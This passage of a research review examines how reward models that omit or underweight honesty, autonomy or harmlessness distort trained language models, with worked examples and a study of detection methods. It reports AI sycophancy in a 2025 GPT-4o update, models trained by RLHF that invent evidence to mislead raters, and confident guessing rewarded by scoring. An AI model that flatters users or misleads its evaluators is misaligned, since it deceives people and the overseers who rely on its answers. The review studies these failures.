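Hosking and colleagues found that preferences gave no weight to harmful content, while harmlessness was the strongest influence in SEAL. The two results are compatible because HH-RLHF, which SEAL used, contains many conversations in which harm is at stake. A weight estimated from preferences describes how much a value influences them on a particular set of prompts, and may be quite different on other prompts.

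Another approach is to count how often a value comes up. In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) sorted 6,501 texts from HH-RLHF into seven classes by hand. Information seeking made up 37% and wisdom and knowledge 31%. The rarest class, at 3.1%, was justice and human or animal rights, which includes autonomy along with privacy, fairness and the treatment of animals. A classifier trained on these labels put 1.76% of the full HH-RLHF dataset in that class, 0.17% of a second dataset and 0.04% of a third, or about eight of its 19,578 texts. The classifier was right on 84% of the 500 texts checked, so most of those eight could be mistakes.

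These shares describe what the conversations are about, not what people rewarded. In HH-RLHF, the share for justice and rights is 1.76% among both the chosen and the rejected answers. A reward model learns from the difference between the two, so equal shares don't show whether people preferred the answer that respected someone's rights. Each text also gets only one label, so a conversation in which an assistant gives accurate medical facts but ignores the patient's stated wishes may be labelled as information seeking. Obi and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that reward models are trained on few examples centred on rights, but little evidence about how much weight the models learn to give rights.

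### What reward models encode

Having a separate output for each dimension doesn't guarantee that a reward model measures them separately. Wang and colleagues fitted ArmoRM's 19 outputs on top of a model that had already learned to predict overall preference, so all 19 draw on the same internal features. In an audit of ArmoRM's scores for 1,600 HH-RLHF answers, 25 of the 171 pairs of outputs had a rank correlation above 0.7, and the outputs formed about five groups. Some output names in the audit, such as "engagement" and "depth", don't appear in ArmoRM's official list on Hugging Face, so the audit's findings about particular outputs are less reliable than its count of correlated pairs, which doesn't depend on the names.

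A reward model output can measure what its name suggests and still be bad at predicting which answer people prefer. On HelpSteer2 pairs that differed mainly in verbosity, the verbosity output gave the wordier answer the higher score 95% of the time. But it gave the higher score to the answer people preferred in only 39% of HH-RLHF pairs.

Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, tested whether a reward model contains information about a given quality. They froze the model and trained a simple classifier to predict human ratings from its internal features. Their benchmark, MRMBench, has six such tests, one for harmlessness and one for each of the five HelpSteer attributes, but none for honesty or autonomy.

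A reward model's average score can hide a weakness on one dimension. RM-Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter reward model, averaged 74.4% on the easier version of the tests, compared with 69.2% for an ordinary Gemma model of similar size. It scored higher on helpfulness (71.7% against 60.1%) but lower on harmlessness (54.5% against 68.7%).

Five reward models scored exactly 90.9% on complexity, which suggests that the classifier was predicting the most common label. Even a good score shows only that the information is present in the model's features, and the final layer, which turns those features into a reward, might not use it. Huo and colleagues report that MRMBench scores correlate strongly with how well policies perform after training, but this correlation doesn't show what happens to values the benchmark doesn't cover.

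In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) come closest to leave-one-out training for reward models. They trained 54 small reward models on the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF, the harmlessness half, or both. The table shows how often the models scored the better answer higher on four RewardBench tests, where guessing would be right half the time.

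| Test | Helpfulness data only | Both | Harmlessness data only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing dangerous requests | 0.2% | 41.6% | 95.8% |
| Refusing offensive requests | 18.7% | 87.0% | 99.0% |
| Answering safe requests that look dangerous | 91.4% | 63.9% | 5.8% |
| Following ordinary instructions | 87.4% | 88.4% | 17.8% |

The models trained without harmlessness data scored the dangerous answer above a refusal almost every time, because it looked more helpful. By contrast, the HelpSteer2 model did very well on safety without safety labels. That model was far larger, and many of the answers in its data came from models that had already had some safety training, so its annotators may have seen few harmful answers that looked helpful. In both cases, the list of labels was a poor guide to what the reward model had learned.

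To see how the two objectives interact, Tanwar and Atanasova found the 10% of neurons that were most active for each one. About half of these were shared, compared with 30% expected by chance. Switching off the shared neurons in a model trained on both halves lowered accuracy by 10.0 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 points on helpfulness tests. Switching off the neurons specific to one objective lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points. The shared group is about twice as large as either objective-specific group by their measure of overlap, but this explains only part of the difference.

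They then copied the activity of the shared neurons from each single-objective model into the model trained on both objectives. On harmlessness tests, the two sets of copied activity mostly changed accuracy in opposite directions. On helpfulness tests there was almost no pattern, so the evidence of conflict is limited to safety. It still suggests that leaving a value out of the training data can change how the model uses the shared neurons, and therefore how it scores the remaining values, in addition to removing the omitted value's contribution to the score.

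### Giving less weight to noisy ratings

A developer with many separate scores still has to choose weights, and some methods derive them from the ratings themselves. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, had a language model rate about 70,000 pairs of answers on ten safety rules, such as respecting privacy and avoiding toxic language. They measured the entropy H of each rule's ratings, which is high when the ratings are spread evenly over many values and zero when they are all the same. Rules with higher entropy were worse at predicting which answer people preferred, with a correlation of −0.96 on PKU-SafeRLHF and −0.84 on HH-RLHF. ENCORE therefore makes each rule's weight proportional to

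e^(−H/2)

so a rule with one more unit of entropy gets 61% as much weight. Accuracy on RewardBench's safety tests was 88.5%, compared with 85.5% when all ten rules had equal weight and 86.0% with a learned gate like ArmoRM's.

Li and colleagues support this with a proof that a rule with maximum entropy gets almost no weight in ordinary training. The proof assumes that such a rule can't distinguish better answers from worse ones, which isn't true in general. Suppose one rule always gives the preferred answer 1 and the rejected answer 0, while another gives every answer 1. ENCORE would give the second rule 41% more weight because its entropy is zero and the first rule's is 0.69, even though only the first rule can tell the answers apart. The longer version of the paper, *ENCORE* (2025), acknowledges the problem of constant ratings but describes it as unlikely in practice.

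The bigger concern for omissions is that ENCORE evaluates each rule by how well it predicts past choices. If annotators paid little attention to a value, its rule will look unreliable, and nothing in the method will raise its weight. In the ten-rule experiment, the rule that answers should condemn violence had unusually high entropy, probably because most answers have no reason to mention violence. It therefore got a low weight, even though it may matter a great deal on the few prompts where it applies. Li and colleagues measured only the reward model's accuracy and didn't train a policy, so the effect of that low weight on a policy's behavior is unknown.

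### Why reward-model accuracy hides omissions

If two dimensions usually rise and fall together in the data, a reward model can omit one and still rank most pairs correctly. A policy trained on that reward can then learn to produce answers that are good on the included dimension and bad on the omitted one.

Suppose people care about polish and honesty, with honesty counting twice as much, and that a policy can write three kinds of answer.

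| Answer | Polish | Honesty | Value to people (polish + 2 × honesty) | Reward without honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor draft | 3 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| Good answer | 7 | 8 | 23 | 7 |
| Confident bluff | 9 | 1 | 11 | 9 |

In the preference data, 96% of the pairs compare a poor draft with a good answer, and 4% compare a good answer with a bluff, so polish and honesty have a correlation of 0.87. A reward model that includes both qualities ranks every pair correctly. One that omits honesty misranks only the pairs with a bluff, so its accuracy is 96%.

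With realistic noise, the difference is even smaller. If a quarter of the human labels are wrong, omitting the honesty score lowers accuracy from 75% to 73%. On a test of 500 pairs, each figure has a 95% confidence interval of almost ±4 points, so a developer could easily conclude that the honesty score was redundant.

Suppose the policy starts with 60% poor drafts, 39% good answers and 1% bluffs, and trains on the reward that omits honesty. The probabilities change by the same rule as in the earlier examples.

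| Amount of training (steps × step size) | Good answers | Bluffs | Average value to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39% | 1% | 14.5 |
| 1 | 82% | 16% | 20.8 |
| 3 | 9% | 91% | 12.1 |

As in the earlier example with three answers, training helps at first but eventually leaves people worse off than before it began. Polish and honesty rise together, as they did in the data, until bluffs replace the good answers. With honesty in the reward, the average value would have approached 23. Omitting honesty therefore loses almost half of the achievable value, although it lowered accuracy by only four points.

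Accuracy misses this for two reasons. It counts each pair equally, so a rare kind of answer barely affects it, even though training makes that answer common if it scores highly. Accuracy also ignores how much higher one answer scores than another, which affects training. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) assumes in its theory that overall preference and the combined attribute scores are positively correlated. Training a policy can make this assumption false, even though it is reasonable for a fixed dataset.

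Real reward models show the same insensitivity. In the longer version of ENCORE, using only the five rules with the lowest entropy reduced accuracy from 88.5% to 87.3%. Five rules picked at random reached 84.3%, compared with 85.5% for all ten with equal weights. Half of the safety rules could be removed with little effect on the benchmark, but nobody has shown that a policy trained on five rules would be nearly as safe as one trained on ten. *BiasReducer* (2026) deliberately uses this insensitivity to make a reward model depend less on an attribute. It chooses the edit that changes the scores most while keeping the fall in accuracy within a set limit.

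Benchmarks also have flaws. In HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues stopped using RewardBench partly because the best models score above 95%, leaving little room to tell them apart. In RewardBench's maths questions, the preferred answers put the result in a box, while the rejected ones use a different format. A reward model can therefore score well on these questions without checking the maths.

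Accuracy is more informative when the test pairs set the omitted value against the remaining ones. In Tanwar and Atanasova's experiment, leaving out the harmlessness data lowered accuracy by one point on ordinary instructions and by 41 points on dangerous requests. But the test's designer has to know which value might be missing before writing such pairs. Even a 41-point drop also doesn't show how often a trained policy would give dangerous answers.

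## Honesty and user autonomy in assistants

The main preference datasets contain few honesty labels and no autonomy labels, so a reward model trained on them may not protect either value well. The evidence on honesty includes a well-documented failure in a deployed assistant and several controlled experiments.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal,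 "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

This is a case of underweighting, because the main reward was still there but counted for less. Adding a reward can have this effect even if nobody decides that honesty matters less, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the main reward scores an honest answer one point above a flattering one, and the thumbs reward scores the flattering answer 1.5 points above the honest one. If the thumbs reward has 30% of the total weight, the honest answer leads by 0.25 points. The two answers tie at 40%, and the flattering answer leads by 0.125 points at 45%.

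We can't tell from this case how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs reward. OpenAI had tested the changes separately and each looked beneficial, so it suspects that the combination caused the problem. Testing every combination of three changes would take eight versions of the model, and OpenAI reports no such experiment. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

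OpenAI's automated evaluations before launch generally looked good. Its safety tests focused on harm by malicious users, and none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they worried more about its tone and style. In A/B tests, which compare versions on a small share of real users, people seemed to like the new model, and OpenAI launched it on that basis. But those tests included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so they partly measured what the new reward had trained the model to increase.

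OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. It has since said it will add sycophancy tests and allow behavioural problems to block a launch. Sycophancy extends beyond that update. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) cites a study in which 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

### Training for warmth

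In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) ran a controlled experiment to test whether training models to be warmer damages their honesty, which the training neither rewards nor penalises. They fine-tuned five models on 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT, after GPT-4o had rewritten the answers to sound warmer, with instructions to keep their content the same. The models learned by imitation, without a reward, so this isn't a removal experiment.

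They then asked factual and medical questions, and added a sentence about the user's feelings or beliefs to some of them. The table shows how much the error rate rose after warmth training.

| Added to the question | Increase in errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

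The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above the average for plain questions. Even so, an increase of 7.4 points is large for models that originally got 4% to 35% of questions wrong, depending on the task. Scores on standard tests of knowledge and maths hardly changed, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test.

To check that fine-tuning itself wasn't responsible, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Across conditions, the change in errors ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. Their 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, had reported this control for only two models.

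Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) later reached a different conclusion in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They fine-tuned three models on 15,870 conversations from the same source, once with the original answers and once with warm rewrites. Averaging their results across the three models gives these changes from the untrained versions, in percentage points.

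| Test | Original answers | Warm rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | −7.0 | −5.7 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | −7.0 | −6.7 |
| MedQA (medical questions) | −5.0 | −5.3 |

Training on the original answers did as much damage as training on the warm ones, so Shi and colleagues attribute the damage to the mismatch between conversational training data and factual tests.

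The two results may be compatible. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold control on GPT-4o and on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters, whereas two of the three models in the later experiment had 8 billion. Small models may lose more knowledge during fine-tuning. The later experiment also used almost ten times as many conversations, and it tested TruthfulQA and MedQA as multiple-choice questions, which give a model less opportunity to soften a correction with a warm tone. Its sycophancy test could hardly have detected an increase, since the models already gave the sycophantic answer about 95% of the time before training.

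Some of Shi and colleagues' own results suggest that warmth still matters. They built a smaller dataset closer to the test tasks and trained one version of each model to be warm on every task and another to match its tone to the task. On MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, the uniformly warm versions scored 15, 29 and 7 points lower than the tone-matched ones. With 125 questions, each difference has a 95% interval of about ±12 points, so the first two are probably not due to chance. But the tone-matched versions had also trained on firm replies to users seeking agreement, which could explain the gap even if warmth does no harm.

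It is therefore unclear how much of the damage warmth itself causes. A better test would be to train models of several sizes on neutral, warm and cold versions of the same answers, then ask them all open-ended questions that include false beliefs. Making a model warmer doesn't always weaken its other values. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), every model became warmer and safer, with a modest loss of general knowledge. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, but they haven't tested whether this preserves both.

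### Rewarding answers that convince people

If raters can't tell whether an answer is correct, they reward whatever makes it convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one, a 7-billion-parameter model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, a model of the same size wrote programs.

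They trained the story model against two reward models, one based on judgements of similar arguments and the other on general chat preferences. To imitate how people check code, they rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests of each program. People then had three minutes to judge the output for each story question and ten minutes to judge each program. The table gives the changes after reinforcement learning, in percentage points.

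| Task and reward | Outputs people approved | Wrong outputs people approved |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | +6.0 | +24.1 |
| Stories, general reward | +9.4 | +23.5 |
| Programming | +14.3 | +18.3 |

Training barely improved correctness on either task. With the general reward, people approved 70.2% of wrong answers about stories, up from 46.7%. The trained models invented evidence, quoted selectively and wrote programs that were harder to read.

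Wen and colleagues presented this as a side effect of standard training, but Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found serious problems in the code. The code never gave the reward models the story, so they couldn't check answers against it. It gave the policy only the beginning, which for about 87% of questions didn't contain enough information to find the answer. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the policy learned to pick the same option, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

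They then repeated the training with the general reward and a newer model that reasoned before answering, and gave both the policy and the reward model the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but shortened the policy's story and again hid the story from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

This last comparison is almost a removal experiment for correctness, because without the story the reward can no longer favour correct answers, only plausible ones. The removal isn't clean, since the policy lost most of the story at the same time. The comparison also shows that a reward meant to include correctness can still omit it in practice, because the judge lacks the information to assess it.

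The original team defends the design in a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. The team argues that many developers shorten long inputs, and that hiding the story imitates raters who have no time to check a long source. The second point is reasonable for some real tasks, but it doesn't explain why the policy should lack the story too. Chandna and colleagues tested only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human study. They accept that rewarding approval creates an incentive to mislead and question only how strongly it operates in ordinary training, so the size of the effect is unknown.

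### Rewarding guesses

A reward can also discourage honesty by giving no credit for "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is one reason models state falsehoods with confidence. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for admitting uncertainty. A model that is 20% sure of an answer therefore earns 0.2 points on average by guessing and none by abstaining, so it maximizes its score by always guessing.

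A penalty for errors changes this. If a wrong answer costs L points, a guess with probability p of being correct earns p − L(1 − p) on average. This is positive only when

p > L/(1 + L)

so a penalty of one point makes guessing worthwhile above 50% confidence, and a penalty of three points makes it worthwhile above 75%.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a revised version of the paper, Kalai and colleagues tested how such scoring affects the choice between two systems. Four leading models of the time answered 4,326 factual questions. A second version of each model answered twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. The scores with and without a penalty imply these shares of correct and wrong answers.

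| Model | Correct, answering once | Correct, with check | Wrong, answering once | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

For GPT-5, the check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers but lowered accuracy by seven points. A developer who selected models by accuracy would reject the check for all four models. With a one-point penalty for errors, the check improved every score. When Kalai and colleagues told the models how they would score errors and abstentions, it helped at every penalty they tried, including zero.

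The argument about incentives is sound, and it also applies to a training reward that gives credit only for correct answers. But this experiment changed how models answered and how people scored them without training any model on either scoring rule, so it doesn't measure how much confident guessing comes from giving no credit for abstaining. Kalai and colleagues trace some errors to earlier training, where a model can't learn facts that appear too rarely in its data.

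### Measuring support for autonomy

Autonomy is harder to define than accuracy. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) uses the related idea of human agency, defined as a person's capacity to willfully shape their future by acting in their environment. It tests six behaviours that should support agency, each with 500 user messages written by GPT-4.1. Another model, o3, scores each reply by starting at ten points and deducting for specific faults. For example, a student who asks for guidance without the answer should get guiding questions, and a reply that gives the full solution loses seven points.

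They tested 25 models released up to 2025, so the scores don't describe the leading assistants of late 2026.

| Behaviour | Average score | Examples of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Asking clarifying questions | 24% | Below 10% for 12 older models, 62–81% for four of the newest |
| Avoiding value manipulation | 42% | Meta 56%, Anthropic 25% |
| Correcting misinformation | 40% | xAI highest, at 51% |
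| Leaving important decisions to the user | 39% | Anthropic 60%, xAI 18% |
| Encouraging learning | 34% | Claude Opus 4.1 62%, GPT-5 43% |
| Maintaining social boundaries | 33% | Claude 3.5 models 89–94%, Claude 4 models 12–24% |

An overall average would hide much of this. Anthropic's models had the best overall results but the worst for avoiding value manipulation, which tests whether a model accepts a user's unusual priorities, such as caring more about palindromes than money. A single autonomy reward could therefore rise while one of the behaviours it covers got worse. Results for social boundaries fell between two generations of Claude, which shows that support for autonomy can decline as models become more capable. A change in rewards or training data could have caused this.

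People can reasonably disagree with some of the scoring. For example, a user might say they are exhausted and ask the assistant to decide whether they should quit their job. The benchmark gives a higher score for leaving the decision to the user, but one could argue that respecting autonomy includes respecting a choice to delegate. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge such disagreements and advise developers not to train models to maximise the scores.

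People agree only weakly when they rate answers for user autonomy. In a study with 468 people, agreement between one person's score and the average of the others' scores was 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement between o3 and the human average was 0.58. A reward model trained on single ratings of autonomy would therefore have very noisy labels, though averaging several ratings of each answer would help.

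### What one conversation reveals

A rater with the facts and enough time to check them can detect many failures of honesty in one conversation. Others are harder to spot, because only repeated questions can distinguish a lucky guess from knowledge, and flattery can look like kindness in a single reply. Still, OpenAI could see within days of fully launching a GPT-4o update that the model had become too flattering.

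Some failures to support autonomy are visible in a single reply, such as pressing a user to abandon their own priorities. But dependence and loss of skill build up over many conversations, and each reply may be just what the user asked for. Suppose every direct answer reduces a student's chance of solving the next problem alone by 0.1% of its current value. One answer makes no noticeable difference, but 500 reduce the chance by 39%. A rater comparing two replies will probably prefer the direct answer, and the preference label can't reflect a loss that appears months later.

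More careful rating should therefore help honesty more than autonomy. Raters who have the source text and more time can catch false claims, but they can't tell from one reply, however carefully they read it, whether someone will still be able to work without the assistant next year. Sturgeon and colleagues, whose tests have the same limit because each covers a single reply, recommend studying longer interactions.

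### Testing an autonomy reward

*HumanAgencyBench* compares finished models, so it can't show the effect of adding or removing an autonomy reward. The removal experiments by Wu, Sun, Zhou and their colleagues covered factuality and safety, among other qualities, but not autonomy.

A suitable experiment would train four versions of the same model: one with an autonomy reward, one with a reward for immediate user approval, one with both, and one with neither. This would show whether omitting autonomy does more harm when training also rewards approval, as the GPT-4o case suggests it might. Three random seeds for each version would take 12 training runs. Another 12 runs without the honesty reward would show whether that reward already protects parts of autonomy, such as by correcting a user's mistaken beliefs.

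The autonomy reward should score the six behaviours separately, and the final tests should use different prompts and judges from those in training. The experimenters would also need to assign people at random to different versions of the assistant for several months. They could then measure how well people solve problems without help, whether they still endorse their decisions, and whether they use the assistant more than they intended. If half of the people using one version can solve a test problem alone, the experiment would need about 1,560 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 45% with another version.

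## Methods for detecting a missing dimension

The autonomy experiment starts from a suspicion that the reward omits autonomy. Developers can't run an experiment of that size for every value people might care about, so they need less resource-intensive ways to find likely omissions.

It is easier to find out what a reward contains than what it lacks. An analyst can look for the qualities that raise the reward in its scores and in the policies trained on it. But a reward omits countless qualities, and most of them, such as the number of vowels in an answer, don't matter. To identify the omissions that matter, the analyst needs other evidence of what people want, such as new judgements, statements of values, or choices that the reward can't explain.

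An omission leaves traces if training pushes the omitted value down. For example, a reward with no safety term may favour detailed answers to dangerous requests. If the value stays where it started, studying the reward's contents won't reveal the omission.

### Judges with and without the criteria

The simplest method has two panels of judges compare a model's answers to the same prompts from before and after training. Only one panel sees the reward's criteria. If that panel prefers the trained model while the other prefers the untrained one, as happened with Scale AI's medical rubrics, the reward probably omits or underweights something. The analyst then reads the judges' reasons on the prompts where the panels disagree, groups the reasons by the quality they concern, and counts each group to produce a list of candidate dimensions.

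Some disagreement between panels is noise. To measure it, the analyst can run another panel without the criteria and count how often the two uninformed panels disagree. Panels with the same standards should also disagree about equally often in each direction, so disagreement that mostly runs one way suggests that their standards differ.

With 500 prompts and three judges, each panel gives 1,500 verdicts, which takes few resources compared with a training run. If a reward model has no written criteria, its own scores can replace the informed panel.

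The method misses any quality on which the two models are equally bad. Its results also depend heavily on what the uninformed judges are told to look for. Ryu and colleagues found that changing the instructions more than quadrupled one model's win rate.

### Describing a reward from its training run

Other methods try to describe what a reward favours without starting from a fixed list. Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, introduce one called Obj-Disco. It takes the reward's scores and a series of checkpoints from one training run, and builds up a description one objective at a time:

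1. It samples 100 prompts and keeps the 25 on which the current description predicts the reward worst.
2. A language model reads how the answers to these prompts changed during training, three prompts at a time, and proposes two objectives for each batch.
3. A judge model scores the answers on each proposed objective. A regression fitted to the earlier checkpoints then picks the objective that most improves predictions of the reward at the last one.
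4. The method keeps that objective only if other judge scores roughly match the first judge's and the average score follows a simple curve over training.

The output is a short list of objectives with weights. For a reward model trained to favour helpfulness, one run returned specific, clear practical advice (0.35), longer answers (0.27) and "increase permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts" (0.08). The last item suggests that harmlessness is missing from the reward model.

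Obj-Disco needs so many judge verdicts that Chen and colleagues consider it practical only with cheap judge models. It also needs saved checkpoints, which outsiders rarely have for commercial models. Repeated runs can give different lists of values. Its main blind spot is a value unrelated to the reward. Such a value can't improve the regression's predictions, so it is never listed, however much people care about it.

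### Reading the preference data

Developers can also look for gaps before training a reward model. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) analyse preference data with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses a long list of numbers as a few active features. They convert both answers in each pair into numbers that represent their meaning, subtract one from the other, and train the autoencoder on the differences. It learns 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair. A language model then describes each feature from five examples, and a regression estimates how much the feature affects people's choices when answer length is held constant.

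The features show what a dataset could measure, even before anyone labels it. If both answers in every pair respect privacy equally well, people's choices can't show how much they care about privacy. Annotators for the PRISM and Community Alignment datasets got the same instruction to start conversations about values, but the answers they saw varied in different ways. PRISM's answers come from 21 models and differ mainly in tone and in whether they engage with a topic. Community Alignment's come from one model that wrote four answers with deliberately diverse values, so they differ more in content.

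The regression then shows which of the measurable qualities people favoured. In LMArena, a site where users vote between two models' answers, a refusal lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, often because users preferred a toxic answer. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the result. Accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, and other scores stayed about the same. They didn't use the reward model to train a policy.

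Such findings need interpretation. In Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 points. The researchers read the examples and found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to the question. A policy could still learn to avoid the topic when it is relevant.

This analysis takes little compute, but it misses a lot. The features capture about two-thirds of what a trained reward model can predict beyond chance and leave the rest unidentified. Movva and colleagues excluded questions with a single correct answer, partly because their numerical representation is unlikely to capture correctness, so the method would probably miss a gap in factuality. With only 32 features, a quality that rarely distinguishes two answers may not get its own feature.

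Sparse autoencoders can also describe what happens inside a model. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) froze a language model and trained a small add-on that could only turn the model's internal features up or down. They trained it on UltraFeedback answers labelled with ArmoRM. UltraFeedback and ArmoRM both include separate honesty scores. They then cancelled the add-on's changes to one group of features at a time and measured the rise in loss, which shows how much worse the fit to the preferences became.

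| Changes cancelled | Loss, 2-billion-parameter model | Loss, 9-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Ethics, safety and honesty features | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Style and formatting features | 5.12 | 3.21 |

The add-on relied far more on style than on honesty or safety, which suggests that training can underweight a value even when the data includes it. But the larger model's score on school maths fell from 76% to zero, so the add-on may not have learned what a model would learn from ordinary training.

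*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) builds a sparse autoencoder into the reward model. The reward is then a weighted sum of tens of thousands of features, whose weights a developer can look up. A weight near zero on a privacy feature would be a warning sign, although other features might cover the same value. The developer can only look up features that have descriptions, which a language model writes from sample texts. If privacy never comes up in those texts, no feature will have a description that mentions it.

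### Rewriting answers to change one quality

If someone suspects that a reward model overlooks a quality, they can change that quality in an answer and see whether the score changes. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, do this for 15 attributes. For each attribute, a language model finds the relevant words in a pair of answers, then makes the higher-scoring answer worse on that attribute and the lower-scoring one better. In one example, a student asks for advice about an exam. Making the preferred answer vaguer lowered its score but kept it above the other answer's score, while making it encourage cheating dropped it below.

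The method needs only the reward model's scores, so it works on models whose weights are secret. It uses 30 rewritten answers for each pair. The researchers chose the list of attributes by hand, and it includes harmlessness and correctness but not honesty or autonomy. A developer can add missing attributes like these but has to identify them without the method's help.

Rewriting an answer to change one attribute can also change others. A more honest version may be longer, for example, and its score may rise because of the length. Comparing it with a version that adds the same length without changing honesty would help separate the two effects.

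### Asking people what they value

A language model can read preference data, guess the principles behind people's choices, group similar guesses, and keep the ones that best predict the choices. But several principles can explain the same choice. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Both answers ask for clarification, and annotators preferred the longer one. They wrote that the shorter one seemed snarky and dismissive, but without those written reasons, their choice could easily be mistaken for a preference for detail.

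The reasons people give for a choice help explain it, but they don't help find values that rarely come up. Bell and colleagues therefore also use statements about how AI should behave that people wrote before talking to any model. A keyword count shows how different the two sources are.

| Theme | Reasons for choices (HelpSteer2) | Stated values (PRISM) |
|---|---|---|
| Directness | 14.2% | 8.3% |
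| Factuality | 25.1% | 33.1% |
| Safety | 2.5% | 10.7% |
| Ethics | 1.8% | 9.1% |
| Fairness | 0.7% | 11.5% |
| Tone | 3.6% | 25.5% |

Fairness comes up 16 times as often in the stated values as in the reasons. Different people wrote the two sets of texts for different purposes, so the ratio isn't exact, but fairness is clearly a candidate for a missing dimension.

Bell and colleagues then trained two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model. The first followed ten principles inferred from choices alone, and the second followed five based on annotators' reasons and five based on stated values. On 100 prompts designed to provoke harm, 37% of the first version's answers contained harmful or violent suggestions, compared with 11% of the second's. The two versions scored almost the same on standard tests of knowledge and social bias, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the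 difference in harmful answers.

This method requires few resources and starts from what people want instead of from the reward. It misses values that people take for granted or can't put into words. It also produces only a list of candidate values, and someone still has to check whether the reward covers them.

### Watching the policy during training

A developer can apply a test for an unrewarded value to the answers that the policy generates during training. Under the covariance law described earlier, scores on the test should fall at the next training step if answers that score well on it tend to receive below-average rewards for their prompt. The only extra work is running the test. Detecting a correlation of −0.1 four times out of five takes about 780 answers, and detecting a correlation of −0.05 equally reliably takes about 3,100.

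This warning can fail when harmful answers are still rare, and it also failed on Lu and Jiang's news summaries. It also helps to sample many answers to each prompt and test only the one with the highest reward, which shows where training could lead before any is done. If 1% of answers are flattering and the reward scores those highest, the highest-scoring of 64 answers is flattering 47% of the time.

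Anomaly detectors can flag a problematic policy without a test for the missing value. Pan and colleagues compare a new policy with a trusted one, whose behaviour people have checked and found acceptable, and measure how much their choices of action differ in the same situations. The table shows how often a detector gave a problematic policy a higher anomaly score than an acceptable one. Guessing would give 50%.

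| Fault in the reward | Average difference | Range of differences |
|---|---|---|
| Underweighting (merging traffic) | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Underweighting (traffic bottleneck) | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Partial coverage (merging traffic) | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Wrong measure (merging traffic) | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Omission (political cost of epidemic rules) | 59.5% | 88.1% |

The range of differences ranked 37 of 42 pairs of policies correctly for the omission. But the average difference did little better than guessing, and averaging with another measure of distance ranked only 45.2% of pairs correctly. A developer who doesn't know what is wrong with the reward can't tell which detector to trust. The test also involved only 13 policies.

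Even a good anomaly detector shows only that a policy behaves differently from a trusted policy, not which value it neglects. It can raise a false alarm when a policy has improved, and it will miss an omission that the trusted policy shares.

### Choices that no weights explain

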